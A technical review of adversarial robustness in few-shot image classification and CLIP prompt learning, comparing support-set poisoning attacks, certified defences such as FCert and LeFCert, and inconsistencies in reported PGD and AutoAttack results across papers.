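*On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data* (2021) reports that accuracy varies drastically depending on which support images a learner receives. An attacker who chooses these labelled images could therefore lower accuracy without altering any pixels, and a perturbation budget would not limit this attack.

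### Attacks on a single class

Tan, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering*, studied an attacker who wants the classifier to fail on only one class. In 5-way 5-shot tasks, the attacker alters all five support images of that class by up to 12/255. The attack draws new queries and new support images for the other four classes at every PGD step, so the altered images should work in any task that includes them.

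The altered images made the classifier mislabel most queries of the target class when they were reused in new tasks. Adding the same perturbations to new pictures of that class worked less well, though it still worked very well for some classes.

Tan and colleagues report an attack success rate, the share of the target class's queries that the classifier gets wrong. This rate isn't comparable with the poisoning results above, which cover all classes. For example, one of their classifiers had 72.7% accuracy on clean Mini-ImageNet tasks. If an attack had a 100% success rate on a class of average difficulty and didn't affect the other four classes, overall accuracy would still be about 58%.

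The proposed defence is a detector that classifies one support image of a class using the other four, filters those four to remove small perturbations, and then classifies the first image again. A large change in the scores suggests poisoning. With the best filter, the change was larger for a poisoned support set than for a clean one in 97.4% to 99.9% of comparisons. However, neither of the two attacks was designed to evade the detector, so these rates may not hold against an attacker who knows about it. The method needs at least two images per class, which rules out 1-shot tasks.

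### Why one figure can't stand in for the other

A classifier can be perfectly robust to support attacks but not to query attacks, or the reverse. CLIP can classify images from the class names alone, so with no support images to attack, only a query attack can affect it, and that may still reduce its accuracy to zero. If a backbone's features didn't change at all under perturbations of 8/255, query attacks at that budget would achieve nothing, but an attacker who switched the labels of the support images could make nearly every answer wrong.

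Robustness to query attacks and robustness to support attacks can still have a common cause. If small pixel changes barely move the features, both attacks become harder, provided the support attacker is also limited to small changes. *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning*, an earlier workshop paper by Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2021), reports a form of adversarial training that significantly improves resistance to both. But query robust accuracy doesn't measure how far features move, so it isn't enough to predict the result of a support attack. The swap results also suggest this, since images designed to fool the aircraft classifier as queries lowered its accuracy by only 13 points when they made up a fifth of the support set.

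### Certified protection for the support set

Certified defences, which prove that a prediction can't change, also exist for support attacks. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) uses a large pretrained model such as CLIP as the backbone. For each class, it measures the distance from the query's features to those of every support image, drops the K′ largest and K′ smallest distances, and averages the rest. It then picks the class with the smallest average.

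Suppose the five distances for the winning class are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and K′ is 1. The trimmed average is 3. An attacker who controls one image can raise this average most by making the smallest distance the largest. Trimming then leaves 3, 4 and 5, with an average of 4. If the distances for another class are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, altering one image can lower its trimmed average from 6 to 5 at most. Since 4 is less than 5, the prediction stays the same even if the attacker alters one image in each class. With an ordinary average, a single extreme image could change the prediction.

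FCert's guarantee covers any change to up to T support images, including their labels, as long as each class keeps the same number of images. It assumes that the backbone is trustworthy and the query is clean. Under these conditions, certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy against support attacks. The FCert paper leaves attacked queries to future work, so the guarantee does not cover the query attacks reported in most few-shot tables.

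Wang, Zou and Jia use small test sets of 20 episodes with one query per class, which gives 100 queries in 5-way tasks. A certified accuracy of 90% would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±6 points even if all the queries were independent.

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) extends the method with LeFCert, which also compares images with the text of the class names. The paper's main test has only 10 episodes of five queries each, so one query changes accuracy by two percentage points. The table shows how certified accuracy (%) on 5-way 10-shot tasks varies with the total number of support images the attacker controls.

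| Dataset | Method | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | FCert | 88 | 84 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert | 98 | 98 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert-LD | 68 | 52 | 38 | 24 | 6 |
| Tiered-ImageNet | FCert | 92 | 88 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiered-ImageNet | LeFCert | 98 | 96 | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiered-ImageNet | LeFCert-LD | 96 | 94 | 74 | 62 | 48 |

With three poisoned images on CIFAR-FS, using text raises the number of certified queries from 36 of 50 with FCert to 48 with LeFCert. Both methods certify none at five poisoned images. With ten images per class, they can discard at most four from each end of the ranking, so an attacker who poisons five images in one class can keep at least one from being discarded.

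LeFCert-LD tolerates more poisoned images only because it faces a weaker attacker, who can change each one by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading that change evenly over a 224×224 colour image would alter each value by less than 0.1/255. The method makes 1,000 noisy copies of each image, cleans them with a diffusion model and averages their features, so a small change to the image can move the average only slightly. Its 48% at seven poisoned images isn't comparable with the zeros above it, which are for an attacker who can replace images arbitrarily.

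Both methods normally certify each query separately, as if the attacker could poison the support set differently for each one. Lai and colleagues also offer a collective version, in which the attacker must choose a single division of the poisoned images among the classes and use it for all queries. With four poisoned images on Tiered-ImageNet, this raises certified accuracy from 71% to 85%. The test used 100 queries per class but only one episode, so it doesn't show how much the result depends on the support set.

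### What the attack must differentiate through

By the time a query attack starts, the head is finished, and PGD only needs gradients through the backbone and the head's fixed weights. A support attack also needs to know how each support image changes the head. For a support image s with features φ(s) and a head with weights W, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}\cdot\frac{\partial W}{\partial \phi(s)}\cdot\frac{\partial \phi(s)}{\partial s}$$

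The middle factor depends on the learner. With class averages, it is 1/K for the image's own class and zero for the others. R2-D2's ridge regression also has an exact formula, but its matrix inverse involves all 25 support images, so altering one image changes the weights for the other four classes too.

No formula gives the weights of MetaOptNet's support vector machine, so a solver has to find them. The attacker then has to differentiate the solution, which MetaOptNet already does in training. Images far enough from the boundary don't influence a support vector machine, so their gradient is zero even if a large change to them would matter. A logistic-regression head also needs a solver, and standard software returns the weights without a gradient. Wang, Zou and Jia fitted a logistic-regression head with such software and attacked it without following its gradient, partly by giving support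 images features similar to the test image's. An attack that follows how the head responds to changed images might do more damage.

MAML fine-tunes the whole network. If it takes one step with learning rate η on the support loss L_S, the effect of a support image on the query loss L_Q is

$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_S(\theta),\qquad \frac{\partial L_Q}{\partial s}=-\eta\,\frac{\partial^2 L_S}{\partial s\,\partial\theta}\,\nabla_{\theta'}L_Q$$

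In a support attack on MAML, the gradient with respect to the support image comes entirely from second derivatives. It is common to ignore second derivatives when training MAML to save computation, but doing so in a support attack would make this gradient exactly zero, and the learner would look immune to the attack. Goldblum and colleagues fine-tune MAML for ten steps per task, so a full attack on their model would have to backpropagate through all ten.

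An attack should take into account any component that cleans images or features, even when the attacker alters only queries. For example, Dong and colleagues use a purifier in GR to clean the features of attacked images. If PGD left the purifier out, it would search for changes that fool a different classifier from the one under test. The purifier would undo some of those changes, which would raise GR's reported robust accuracy by an unknown amount. Attacks on defences that adjust CLIP at test time should likewise include the adjustment.

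### When queries affect one another

Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each internal value h by the mean μ and variance σ² of a batch of images (c is a small constant that prevents division by zero):

$$\hat h_i=\frac{h_i-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2+c}}$$

At test time, an ordinary classifier with batch normalization uses a fixed mean and variance saved from training. Some few-shot code, including some versions of MAML, computes them from the query batch instead, so the prediction for one query depends on the other queries in the batch.

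Suppose five queries have the values 2.0, 2.5, 3.2, 3.5 and 3.8, with a mean of 3.0, and the classifier assigns class A to values above the mean. It correctly classifies the query at 3.2, which belongs to class A. If an attacker raises the other four values by 0.3, the mean rises to 3.24 and the classifier gets the unaltered query wrong. If the attacker raises all five values by 0.3, the mean also rises by 0.3 and no prediction changes.

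Query-batch statistics can make a model look weaker or stronger, depending on what else is in the batch. They also undermine the definition of robust accuracy, which treats each image separately. AutoAttack, for example, passes only the images the model still classifies correctly to its next attack. This changes the batch, so predictions may change before the next attack perturbs any image. PGD code that removes images once the model misclassifies them has the same problem.

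It is unclear how much this affects published robust accuracies. An experimenter can check for the effect by saving the attacked queries and classifying them again in different batches, some mixed with clean images. If the predictions change, the network should use fixed statistics or ones computed from the support images alone.

### Fine-tuning on attacked images at test time

A defender can also attack the support images and fine-tune the classifier on the altered versions. This is a defence against query attacks, and resisting those doesn't show that the classifier resists poisoned support images.

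The table shows the effect on MAML-based models. The Mini-ImageNet and Omniglot figures for the first four models come from Goldblum and colleagues, who used PGD-20 at 8/255 on 5-shot tasks. Wang and colleagues tested R-MAML with PGD-10 at 2/255 on 1-shot tasks. "Both" means training on attacked query and support images.

| Model | Dataset | Clean, ordinary fine-tuning | Robust, ordinary fine-tuning | Clean, adversarial fine-tuning | Robust, adversarial fine-tuning |
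|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | Mini-ImageNet | 60.25 | 0.03 | 32.45 | 1.55 |
| AQ | Mini-ImageNet | 33.45 | 23.07 | 33.03 | 23.29 |
| Both | Mini-ImageNet | 29.98 | 22.55 | 30.44 | 23.03 |
| ADML | Mini-ImageNet | 47.75 | 18.49 | 47.27 | 20.23 |
| AQ | Omniglot | 97.27 | 95.85 | 97.51 | 96.14 |
| Both | Omniglot | 95.61 | 77.73 | 97.46 | 95.65 |
| R-MAML | Mini-ImageNet | 40.9 | 22.9 | 39.6 | 23.5 |

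Adversarial fine-tuning raises the robust accuracy of an undefended MAML only slightly and lowers its clean accuracy by almost 28 points. It changes the robust accuracy of AQ and R-MAML by less than a point, and AQ's gain of 0.22 points on Mini-ImageNet could easily be due to chance.

The large exception is the model trained on both kinds of attacked image, which gains 17.92 points on Omniglot. The same kind of model gains only 0.48 points on Mini-ImageNet, so Goldblum and colleagues' own results don't support, as a general rule, their conclusion that models trained this way suffer a massive loss of robustness without adversarial fine-tuning.

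Changing which layers adapt helped AQ more. When Goldblum and colleagues trained and tested it with only the last layer adapting to each task, its accuracy on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet rose from 33.45% to 40.06% on clean images and from 23.07% to 25.15% under attack, without the extra computation of attacking support images.

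## Few-shot robustness of CLIP models adapted by prompt learning

AQ did better when only its last layer adapted to each task. Prompt learning goes further by freezing every weight of a large pretrained network and training only a few extra input vectors. Since 2024, several studies have used it to make CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, resist attacks using only 1 to 16 labelled images per class. The studies below all train with 2-step PGD and test with PGD-100 at 1/255, but their average robust accuracies at 16 shots range from 3.86% to 73.53%.

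### CLIP and adversarial prompt learning

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million pairs of images and captions, so that a picture and its caption get similar features. To classify an image, the user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP chooses the class whose sentence has the most similar features. With z for the image features and w_c for the text features of class c,

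$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{\cos(z,\,w_c)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(z,\,w_j)/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ, about 0.01 in CLIP, turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability.

In *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured a clean accuracy of 61.91% for zero-shot CLIP, averaged over 11 datasets. A PGD-100 attack with a perturbation budget of 1/255 lowered the average to 4.26%.

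Prompt learning trains vectors that replace or extend the words describing each class (text prompts), vectors added to the image encoder's input (visual prompts), or both. Adversarial prompt learning is ordinary adversarial training that updates only these vectors. Text prompts change only the class descriptions, so an attack can still shift the image features as far as it could in ordinary CLIP.

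### How the test differs from episodes

| | Episodic studies | CLIP studies |
|---|---|---|
| Classes per task | Usually 5 | All classes of a dataset, from 10 to 1,000 |
| Labelled images per class | 1 or 5 | 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 |
| Test images | 75 queries in each of about 2,000 episodes | The dataset's test set |
| Image size | 32×32 or 84×84 | 224×224 |
| Usual budget | 8/255 | 1/255, sometimes 4/255 |
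| Headline figure | Average over episodes | Average over 11 datasets |

The 11 datasets cover general objects (ImageNet and Caltech101), textures (DTD), satellite images (EuroSAT), scenes (SUN397), human actions (UCF101), and the narrower subjects of pets, flowers, food, cars and aircraft. If the test sets were balanced, a model that always predicted the same class would score 10% on EuroSAT, 0.1% on ImageNet and just under 2% on average. An average accuracy of 10% is therefore well above the baseline, but in a 5-way episode it would be half the baseline of 20%.

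The attacks are also much smaller. At 1/255, a pixel value of 100 can only range from 99 to 101. Even though the images are larger, the greatest possible ℓ2 change is 1.52, compared with 4.56 for Mini-ImageNet at 8/255.

"Few-shot" also means something different here than in episodic studies, which test on classes that were absent from training. CLIP may have been trained on many pictures of dogs and aircraft before it gets its 16 labelled examples. A closer equivalent is the base-to-new test, which trains the prompts on half of a dataset's classes and tests them on the other half. Zhou and colleagues report that their method scored 38.05% under attack on the base classes and 21.86% on the new ones.

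### The main studies from 2024 to 2026

Adversarial prompt tuning (APT), from 2024, trains only the text prompts. It was designed for a CLIP model whose image encoder was already adversarially trained, and it offers almost no protection with an ordinary encoder.

Zhou and colleagues introduced FAP, which adds two trainable prompt vectors to each of the first nine layers of both encoders and computes the text prompts from the visual ones. Its training loss encourages correct predictions on clean images and similar predictions on clean and attacked versions of an image, but also pushes the image features of the two versions apart. They trained for 10 epochs and averaged results over three runs.

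Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed APD in *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models*. (This is a different team from the Luo, Zhang and colleagues who warned of a "sampling lottery".) APD trains two copies of CLIP at once. The teacher receives clean images, and the student receives attacked versions and learns to match the teacher's outputs. Training lasts 50 epochs and uses 16 vectors in each of 12 layers.

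*Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents ER-APT, which changes the training attack. It maintains nine altered versions of each image, takes a PGD step on each, keeps the three with the highest loss, and creates six more by adding noise or blending pairs. Training with ER-APT took 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as training FAP on four datasets.

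The most recent method, CLBP (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*), computes visual prompts from the class descriptions, then uses the resulting image features to adjust the text prompts for that image. At test time, CLBP does this for 32 randomly altered views of the image and combines the predictions.

All these methods used two PGD steps in training, with ε = 1/255 and α = 1/255. The table shows their 16-shot accuracies in per cent, averaged over the 11 datasets. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are image encoders that split each image into patches of 32×32 and 16×16 pixels, respectively. ViT-L/14 is a larger encoder with 14×14 patches.

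| Method | Backbone | Clean | PGD-100 at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT-style text prompts | ViT-B/32 | 60.73 | 6.42 |
| APT-style text prompts | ViT-B/16 | 74.42 | 3.86 |
| APT-style text prompts | ViT-L/14 | 82.89 | 38.03 |
| FAP | ViT-B/32 | 65.32 | 34.61 |
| FAP | ViT-B/16 | 75.34 | 45.25 |
| FAP | ViT-L/14 | 78.66 | 69.95 |
| APD | ViT-B/16 | 75.73 | 48.38 |
| APD | ViT-L/14 | 81.58 | 73.53 |
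| ER-APT | ViT-B/32 | 66.60 | 36.22 |
| CLBP | ViT-B/32 | 72.67 | 65.08 |

FAP's robust accuracy doubles between ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, a gain of 35.34 points. On a fixed backbone, ER-APT and APD improve on FAP by less than 4 points. The ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 figures are all from Luo and colleagues. The backbone may not be the main cause of FAP's rise from 34.61% with ViT-B/32 to 45.25% with ViT-B/16. When Zhou and colleagues trained FAP on ImageNet and tested it on all 11 datasets, ViT-B/16 did slightly worse than ViT-B/32. Luo and colleagues trained for five times as many epochs as Zhou and colleagues and used longer prompts in more layers, which could matter more than the backbone. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, increasing the number of prompted layers from 2 to 10 raised accuracy under PGD-100 from 19.0% to 58.0%.

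The ViT-L/14 figures may be less reliable. Text prompts don't change the image encoder, yet their robust accuracy is 3.86% with ViT-B/16 and 38.03% with ViT-L/14. Luo and colleagues describe the larger network as more robust, which may be right, but PGD may also be failing on it more often. At a temperature of 0.01, a similarity difference of 0.2 becomes a logit gap of 20, which is large enough for rounding to weaken an attack on the cross-entropy loss. The paper reports AutoAttack results only for ViT-B/16. Running AutoAttack on ViT-L/14 would show whether 73.53% is close to the true robust accuracy.

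### From one shot to sixteen

The next table gives average accuracy for ViT-B/32 under PGD-100 at 1/255. AdvTP is the APT-style method, and AdvVP uses only visual prompts. AdvVLP and AdvMaPLe use both text and visual prompts, which AdvVLP trains independently and AdvMaPLe links.

| Shots per class | AdvTP | AdvVP | AdvVLP | AdvMaPLe | FAP | ER-APT | FAP, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
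| 1 | 3.75 | 14.04 | 9.01 | 8.58 | 7.88 | 10.06 | 35.42 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 13.20 | 14.18 | 12.36 | 14.05 | 17.89 | 48.17 |
| 4 | 4.55 | 13.08 | 18.80 | 18.07 | 19.59 | 25.05 | 53.38 |
| 8 | 5.71 | 13.77 | 26.62 | 25.78 | 29.51 | 33.86 | 62.17 |
| 16 | 6.42 | 14.28 | 30.84 | 32.98 | 34.61 | 36.22 | 65.32 |

The ranking of the six methods depends on the number of shots. AdvVP is the best at one shot but the second worst at 16, because it barely improves with more images, whereas FAP gains 26.73 points over the same range. Reporting only 16-shot results would therefore mislead readers who have one image per class about which method to use.

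The last column shows a drop in clean accuracy that robust accuracy doesn't measure. Untrained CLIP scores 61.91% on clean images, more than 26 points above FAP trained on one attacked image per class. On the flowers dataset, FAP scores 10.40% at one shot, compared with 66.90% for untrained CLIP. FAP needs eight shots to match CLIP's average clean accuracy.

At one shot, Liu and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 41.13% for CLBP and an average of about 2.43% for the earlier methods. The 2.43% appears to be a mistake, because it equals FAP's one-shot result on UCF101 alone, while FAP's average over all 11 datasets is 7.88%. The four earlier methods in Liu and colleagues' 16-shot table (AdvVP, AdvVLP, AdvMaPLe and FAP) average 9.88% at one shot, and the best of them scores 14.04%. CLBP still leads each of them by at least 27 points under this attack.

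### What an average over 11 datasets hides

FAP's 16-shot average of 34.61% includes 67.33% on Caltech101 and 7.97% on the aircraft dataset. Few users would care about the average of those two tasks. Averaging also lets one small dataset strongly affect comparisons. FAP leads AdvVLP by 3.77 points on average, but EuroSAT alone accounts for 54% of that lead, and Food101 adds another 25%. FAP is only slightly ahead across the other nine datasets combined, and is level or behind on four of them.

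Some of these gaps come from failed training runs. Zhou and colleagues report a 16-shot clean accuracy of 43.30% for AdvVLP on Food101, with a standard deviation of 29.85 over three runs. Two runs at 64.4% and one at 1.1% would produce exactly this mean and standard deviation, and 1.1% is about the accuracy a model would get by predicting the same class for every image, since there are 101 classes. The robust accuracy, 16.50% with a standard deviation of 10.83, is consistent with two runs near 24% and one near 1%. AdvVP shows the same pattern on pets (56.40%, standard deviation 38.18). The averages therefore reflect both how robust a method is when training works and how often training collapses. Both matter to users, but a user can notice a collapsed model and retrain it.

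A collapsed model can raise a method's average robust accuracy. At one shot on EuroSAT, AdvVP scores 9.87% on clean images and 9.80% under attack. EuroSAT has ten classes, so a model that gave nearly every image the same label would score about the same. The 9.80% is the highest one-shot robust accuracy on EuroSAT among the methods in the table, and it adds 0.89 points to AdvVP's leading average.

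On EuroSAT, AdvVLP's accuracy is higher under attack than on clean images, both at 16 shots (17.30% versus 15.50%) and at 8 shots (12.23% versus 10.87%). This can happen because Zhou and colleagues' testing procedure scores clean and attacked images separately, so an image that the model initially gets wrong counts as robust if the attack happens to push it into the right class. The effect is probably small on datasets where the model works well.

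A copying error in ER-APT's Food101 results seems to have inflated its average robust accuracy at 8 shots. Jia and colleagues report clean accuracy on Food101 of 58.60%, 75.87%, 83.70% and 65.70% at 2, 4, 8 and 16 shots. The first three values almost match ER-APT's results on flowers (58.60%, 75.83% and 83.77%), and an 18-point fall with twice as many examples would be strange. Robust accuracy on Food101 also drops, from 55.63% at 8 shots to 26.87% at 16. If the true 8-shot robust accuracy were about the same as FAP's 23.20%, ER-APT's 8-shot average would be 30.91% instead of 33.86%, and its lead over FAP would shrink from 4.35 points to 1.40. The 16-shot average doesn't seem to be affected.

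### PGD-100 and four uses of the name AutoAttack

Luo and colleagues test with 100 attack steps, but the step size, α = 1/255, equals the whole perturbation budget, which limits what those steps can do. When the attack starts from the original image, a pixel with value 100 can only take the values 99, 100 or 101.

Two sets of results suggest that most of the hundred steps add little to the attack. Liu and colleagues trained three of the earlier methods on ImageNet and attacked them on ten datasets with ten steps of the same size. Robust accuracy averaged 23.96% for FAP, 24.15% for AdvVLP and 24.37% for AdvMaPLe. The PGD-100 results that Jia and colleagues list for the same datasets average 24.28%, 23.36% and 24.00%, respectively. The 90 extra steps had no visible effect, although differences below a percentage point mean little because the models came from different training runs.

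AutoAttack's adaptive steps and second loss do affect reported robust accuracy. Zhou and colleagues ran AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 1/255 on prompts trained with 16 shots of ImageNet and tested on all 11 datasets. The PGD-100 column uses the averages listed by Jia and colleagues.

| Method | PGD-100 | AutoAttack, two parts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvVP | 13.56% | 12.52% | 1.04 points |
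| AdvVLP | 23.25% | 16.98% | 6.27 points |
| AdvMaPLe | 23.93% | 17.40% | 6.53 points |
| FAP | 24.23% | 17.41% | 6.82 points |

Under AutoAttack, FAP loses 28% of its measured robust accuracy, and its lead over AdvMaPLe shrinks from 0.30 points to 0.01. This version of AutoAttack included only two attacks, APGD with the cross-entropy loss and APGD with the DLR loss. Zhou and colleagues left out FAB and Square Attack because, they argue, prompt learning doesn't rely on misleading gradients. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, would have tested that argument. Including the two omitted attacks could have lowered the reported accuracies further but not raised them.

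The other papers use the name AutoAttack differently. Luo and colleagues ran it at 1/255 on ViT-B/16 and show the results as a chart, without listing the attacks. They report that accuracy dropped significantly for every method compared with PGD-100, and was nearly zero for text prompts on many datasets. APD's lead over FAP was 3.42 points, compared with 3.13 under PGD-100, so the comparison between those two methods looks sound even if both robust accuracies under PGD-100 were too high.

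Jia and colleagues state that they used the standard version with all four attacks, also at 1/255. Their 16-shot results go the wrong way:

| Method | PGD-100, average | AutoAttack, average |
|---|---|---|
| FAP | 34.61% | 37.45% |
| ER-APT | 36.22% | 40.74% |

AutoAttack should not leave a model with higher accuracy than PGD-100 does, but FAP's accuracy is higher under AutoAttack on eight of the 11 datasets, including ImageNet (41.87%, against 22.90% under PGD-100). On Caltech101 it falls from 67.33% under PGD-100 to 24.53% under AutoAttack, although FAP scored 61.17% there under Zhou and colleagues' two-part version of AutoAttack, with prompts not trained on Caltech101. Swapped column labels might explain the odd results on individual datasets but not the higher average, because reordering the columns doesn't change the average. Attacking normalised images would shrink the real perturbation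 budget, which might explain the higher accuracies but not the drop on Caltech101. The AutoAttack table is therefore poor evidence for ER-APT's 3.29-point lead, and the PGD-100 averages are better upper bounds on robust accuracy.

Liu and colleagues used the same two APGD attacks as Zhou and colleagues, but only on DTD, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. CLBP's robust accuracy was 31.86% and FAP's was 10.47%. The FAP figure matches Zhou and colleagues' result for prompts trained on ImageNet. If Liu and colleagues trained CLBP on DTD for this test, CLBP had an advantage unrelated to its design.

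AutoAttack's code also has a "plus" version with six attacks and more restarts, so a paper needs to give the version as well as the name. The number of classes also affects how thorough the targeted attacks are, because they try nine wrong classes by default. That covers all the wrong classes on EuroSAT but fewer than 1% of the 999 on ImageNet.

### Random views and repeated attacks

CLBP's average 16-shot robust accuracy of 65.08% is nearly twice FAP's. CLBP retains 90% of its clean accuracy under attack, while FAP retains 53%. The main results come from a single run of PGD-100 per image, but Liu and colleagues also report results for repeating the attack from new starting points at the same budget.

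| Dataset | CLBP, one run | CLBP, eight runs | FAP, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 85.2% | 54.9% | 41.00% |
| DTD | 57.6% | 37.8% | 31.33% |

CLBP loses about 35% of its robust accuracy on both datasets. For comparison, attacking from twenty starting points lowered AQ's accuracy on Mini-ImageNet by 1.21 points. On DTD, eight runs at 1/255 lowered accuracy more than one run at 4/255, which left it at about 47%. A single run evidently misses many perturbations that would fool the model.

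The likely reason is the 32 random views. The gradient depends on which views CLBP draws, so each PGD step follows a noisy signal, and a change that fools the classifier with one set of views may fail with the next. If every pets image had a 14.8% chance of being misclassified in each run, independently of the other runs, only 28% would survive all eight. The measured figure is 54.9%, so many images do seem to resist every run, but accuracy falls steadily over one, two, four and eight runs and may keep falling with more.

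Part of the drop may come from the classifier's randomness rather than the attack. The classifier draws random views of each image and gets some images wrong only on certain draws, so eight runs are more likely to include an error than one run. Classifying each clean image eight times, and counting it as correct only if all eight predictions are correct, would measure this effect.

CLBP's ablations also suggest that the random views contribute to its robustness. With the fixed text description, the visual prompts and the text adjustment all switched off, CLBP still scored 84.46% under attack on Caltech101, 17 points more than FAP. Most of the measured robustness on that dataset must therefore come from the remaining components, which presumably included the random views.

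The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random draws at every step. Liu and colleagues used four draws. Under this attack, CLBP kept 73.14% accuracy on Caltech101 and 28.72% on DTD, and the DTD figure is lower than any they report under PGD or AutoAttack. They conclude that CLBP's gain doesn't come from misleading gradients. R-TPT, another defence that uses random views, kept 45.80% and 12.77%, so the results support a gain over R-TPT, but not the 65.08% average, which comes from the weaker attack. Four draws is also few, since AutoAttack's version for random models averages 20.

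### Defences that act only at test time

Some defences require no training and instead alter the input or the prompts at test time. Test-Time Counterattack (TTC), from 2025, adds a little noise to each image and measures how far its features move. The features of attacked images tend to be unusually stable, so when TTC finds such an image, it searches for a second small change that moves the features as far as possible from where the attacker put them.

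Write f for CLIP's classifier and c(x) for this second change. The classifier in use is then f(x + c(x)), and the two kinds of attacker solve different problems:

$$\text{unaware: }\max_{\delta}L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\qquad\text{aware: }\max_{\delta}L\big(f(x+\delta+c(x+\delta)),y\big)$$

In TTC's own tests, the attacker knew CLIP's weights but not that a counterattack would follow. An attack built for CLIP alone often leaves the image just beyond the boundary between two classes, where moving it in almost any direction can restore the right answer. An attacker who knew about the counterattack would look for changes that still fool CLIP after it.

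Liu and colleagues compare test-time defences under PGD-10 at 1/255, averaged over ten datasets. Unmodified CLIP scores 2.29%, TTC 38.69%, and SCC, a later defence that checks whether several views agree, 49.71%. Among the methods that train prompts on ImageNet, AdvVP scores 15.62%; FAP, AdvVLP and AdvMaPLe score about 24%; and CLBP scores 52.77%. Liu and colleagues call the attack white-box, which is accurate for TTC only if the attack's gradients passed through the counterattack, as the second formula requires. If the attack used CLIP's gradients alone, the comparison favours TTC over FAP, because the attack accounts for FAP's prompts, which are part of the network, but not for TTC's counterattack.

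An attack on TTC would have to average over the noise that TTC adds and differentiate through the counterattack's search, much as a support attack on MAML has to differentiate through fine-tuning. The EOT results for CLBP and R-TPT partly address this by accounting for random views, but they don't show how TTC or SCC would perform against an attacker who knows the defence. TTC's 38.69% can't be ranked against FAP's 24% until someone tests TTC against such an attacker.

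## Why one method has different figures in different papers

Like test-time defences, episodic methods can be hard to rank even when papers name the same attack and budget. AQ's reported robust accuracy on 5-way 5-shot Mini-ImageNet tasks ranges from 16.69% to 45.46% across six papers from 2019 to 2024.

### AQ in six papers

Five of the six papers appear earlier in this report. The sixth, *Long-term Cross Adversarial Training* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), re-implemented AQ as a baseline for LCAT, a method that alternates between five epochs on clean images and five on attacked ones. This is a different team from the Liu, Liu and colleagues who proposed CLBP. In the table, a dash means that the paper's main text doesn't give the setting, and accuracies are in per cent.

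| Paper | Backbone | Head | Training budget | Test budget | Attack | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldblum and colleagues | – | MAML (all layers adapt) | 8/255 | 8/255 | PGD-20 | 33.45 | 23.07 |
| Goldblum and colleagues | – | ProtoNet | 8/255 | 8/255 | PGD-20 | 52.04 | 27.99 |
| Goldblum and colleagues | R2-D2's own | R2-D2 | 8/255 | 8/255 | PGD-20 | 57.87 | 31.52 |
| Goldblum and colleagues | ResNet-12 | MetaOptNet | 8/255 | 8/255 | PGD-20 | 60.71 | 28.08 |
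| Liu and colleagues | – | ProtoNet | 8/255 | 8/255 | PGD-20 | 39.89 | 26.01 |
| Liu and colleagues | – | R2-D2 | 8/255 | 8/255 | PGD-20 | 35.06 | 23.89 |
| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-12 | MetaOptNet | 8/255 | 8/255 | PGD-20 | 45.44 | 19.17 |
| Dong and colleagues, GR | ResNet-12 | – | 8/255 | 8/255 | PGD-20 | 64.47 | 30.80 |
| Subramanya and Pirsiavash | ResNet-18 | – | 8/255 | 8/255 | PGD-20 | 59.32 | 32.18 |
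| Subramanya and Pirsiavash | DenseNet-161 | – | 8/255 | 8/255 | PGD-20 | 55.97 | 16.69 |
| Duan and colleagues | ResNet-12 | MAML (all layers adapt) | 2/255 | 2/255 | PGD-10 | 64.85 | 45.46 |
| Dong and colleagues, RESISTANCE | ResNet-12 | – | 8/255 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 64.47 | 25.72 |

Only a few of these differences, such as the fall from 30.80% to 25.72%, have a single cause. Clean accuracy is identical in the two rows, so the network is presumably the same, and the change from PGD-20 to AutoAttack accounts for the drop, apart from sampling error.

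Goldblum and colleagues swapped heads and backbones to separate their effects. On R2-D2's backbone, replacing ridge regression with MetaOptNet's support vector machine lowered robust accuracy from 31.52% to 24.68%. Replacing that backbone with ResNet-12 then raised it to 28.08%. The 3.44-point gap between R2-D2 and MetaOptNet in the table therefore combines a 6.84-point loss from the head with a 3.40-point gain from the backbone. With ordinary training, the two heads have almost the same clean accuracy on R2-D2's backbone (73.02% and 73.15%), so clean accuracy would not have predicted the difference. Because AQ trains the backbone through the head, the 6.84 points include the head's influence on the features.

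The two rows from Subramanya and Pirsiavash differ only in the backbone. DenseNet-161 probably does worse because AQ's training recipe suits it badly, not because it is inherently fragile. When Subramanya and Pirsiavash trained the same two networks adversarially on all classes at once and fitted a linear head, robust accuracy was only 3.52 points lower with DenseNet-161 (27.11% against 30.63%).

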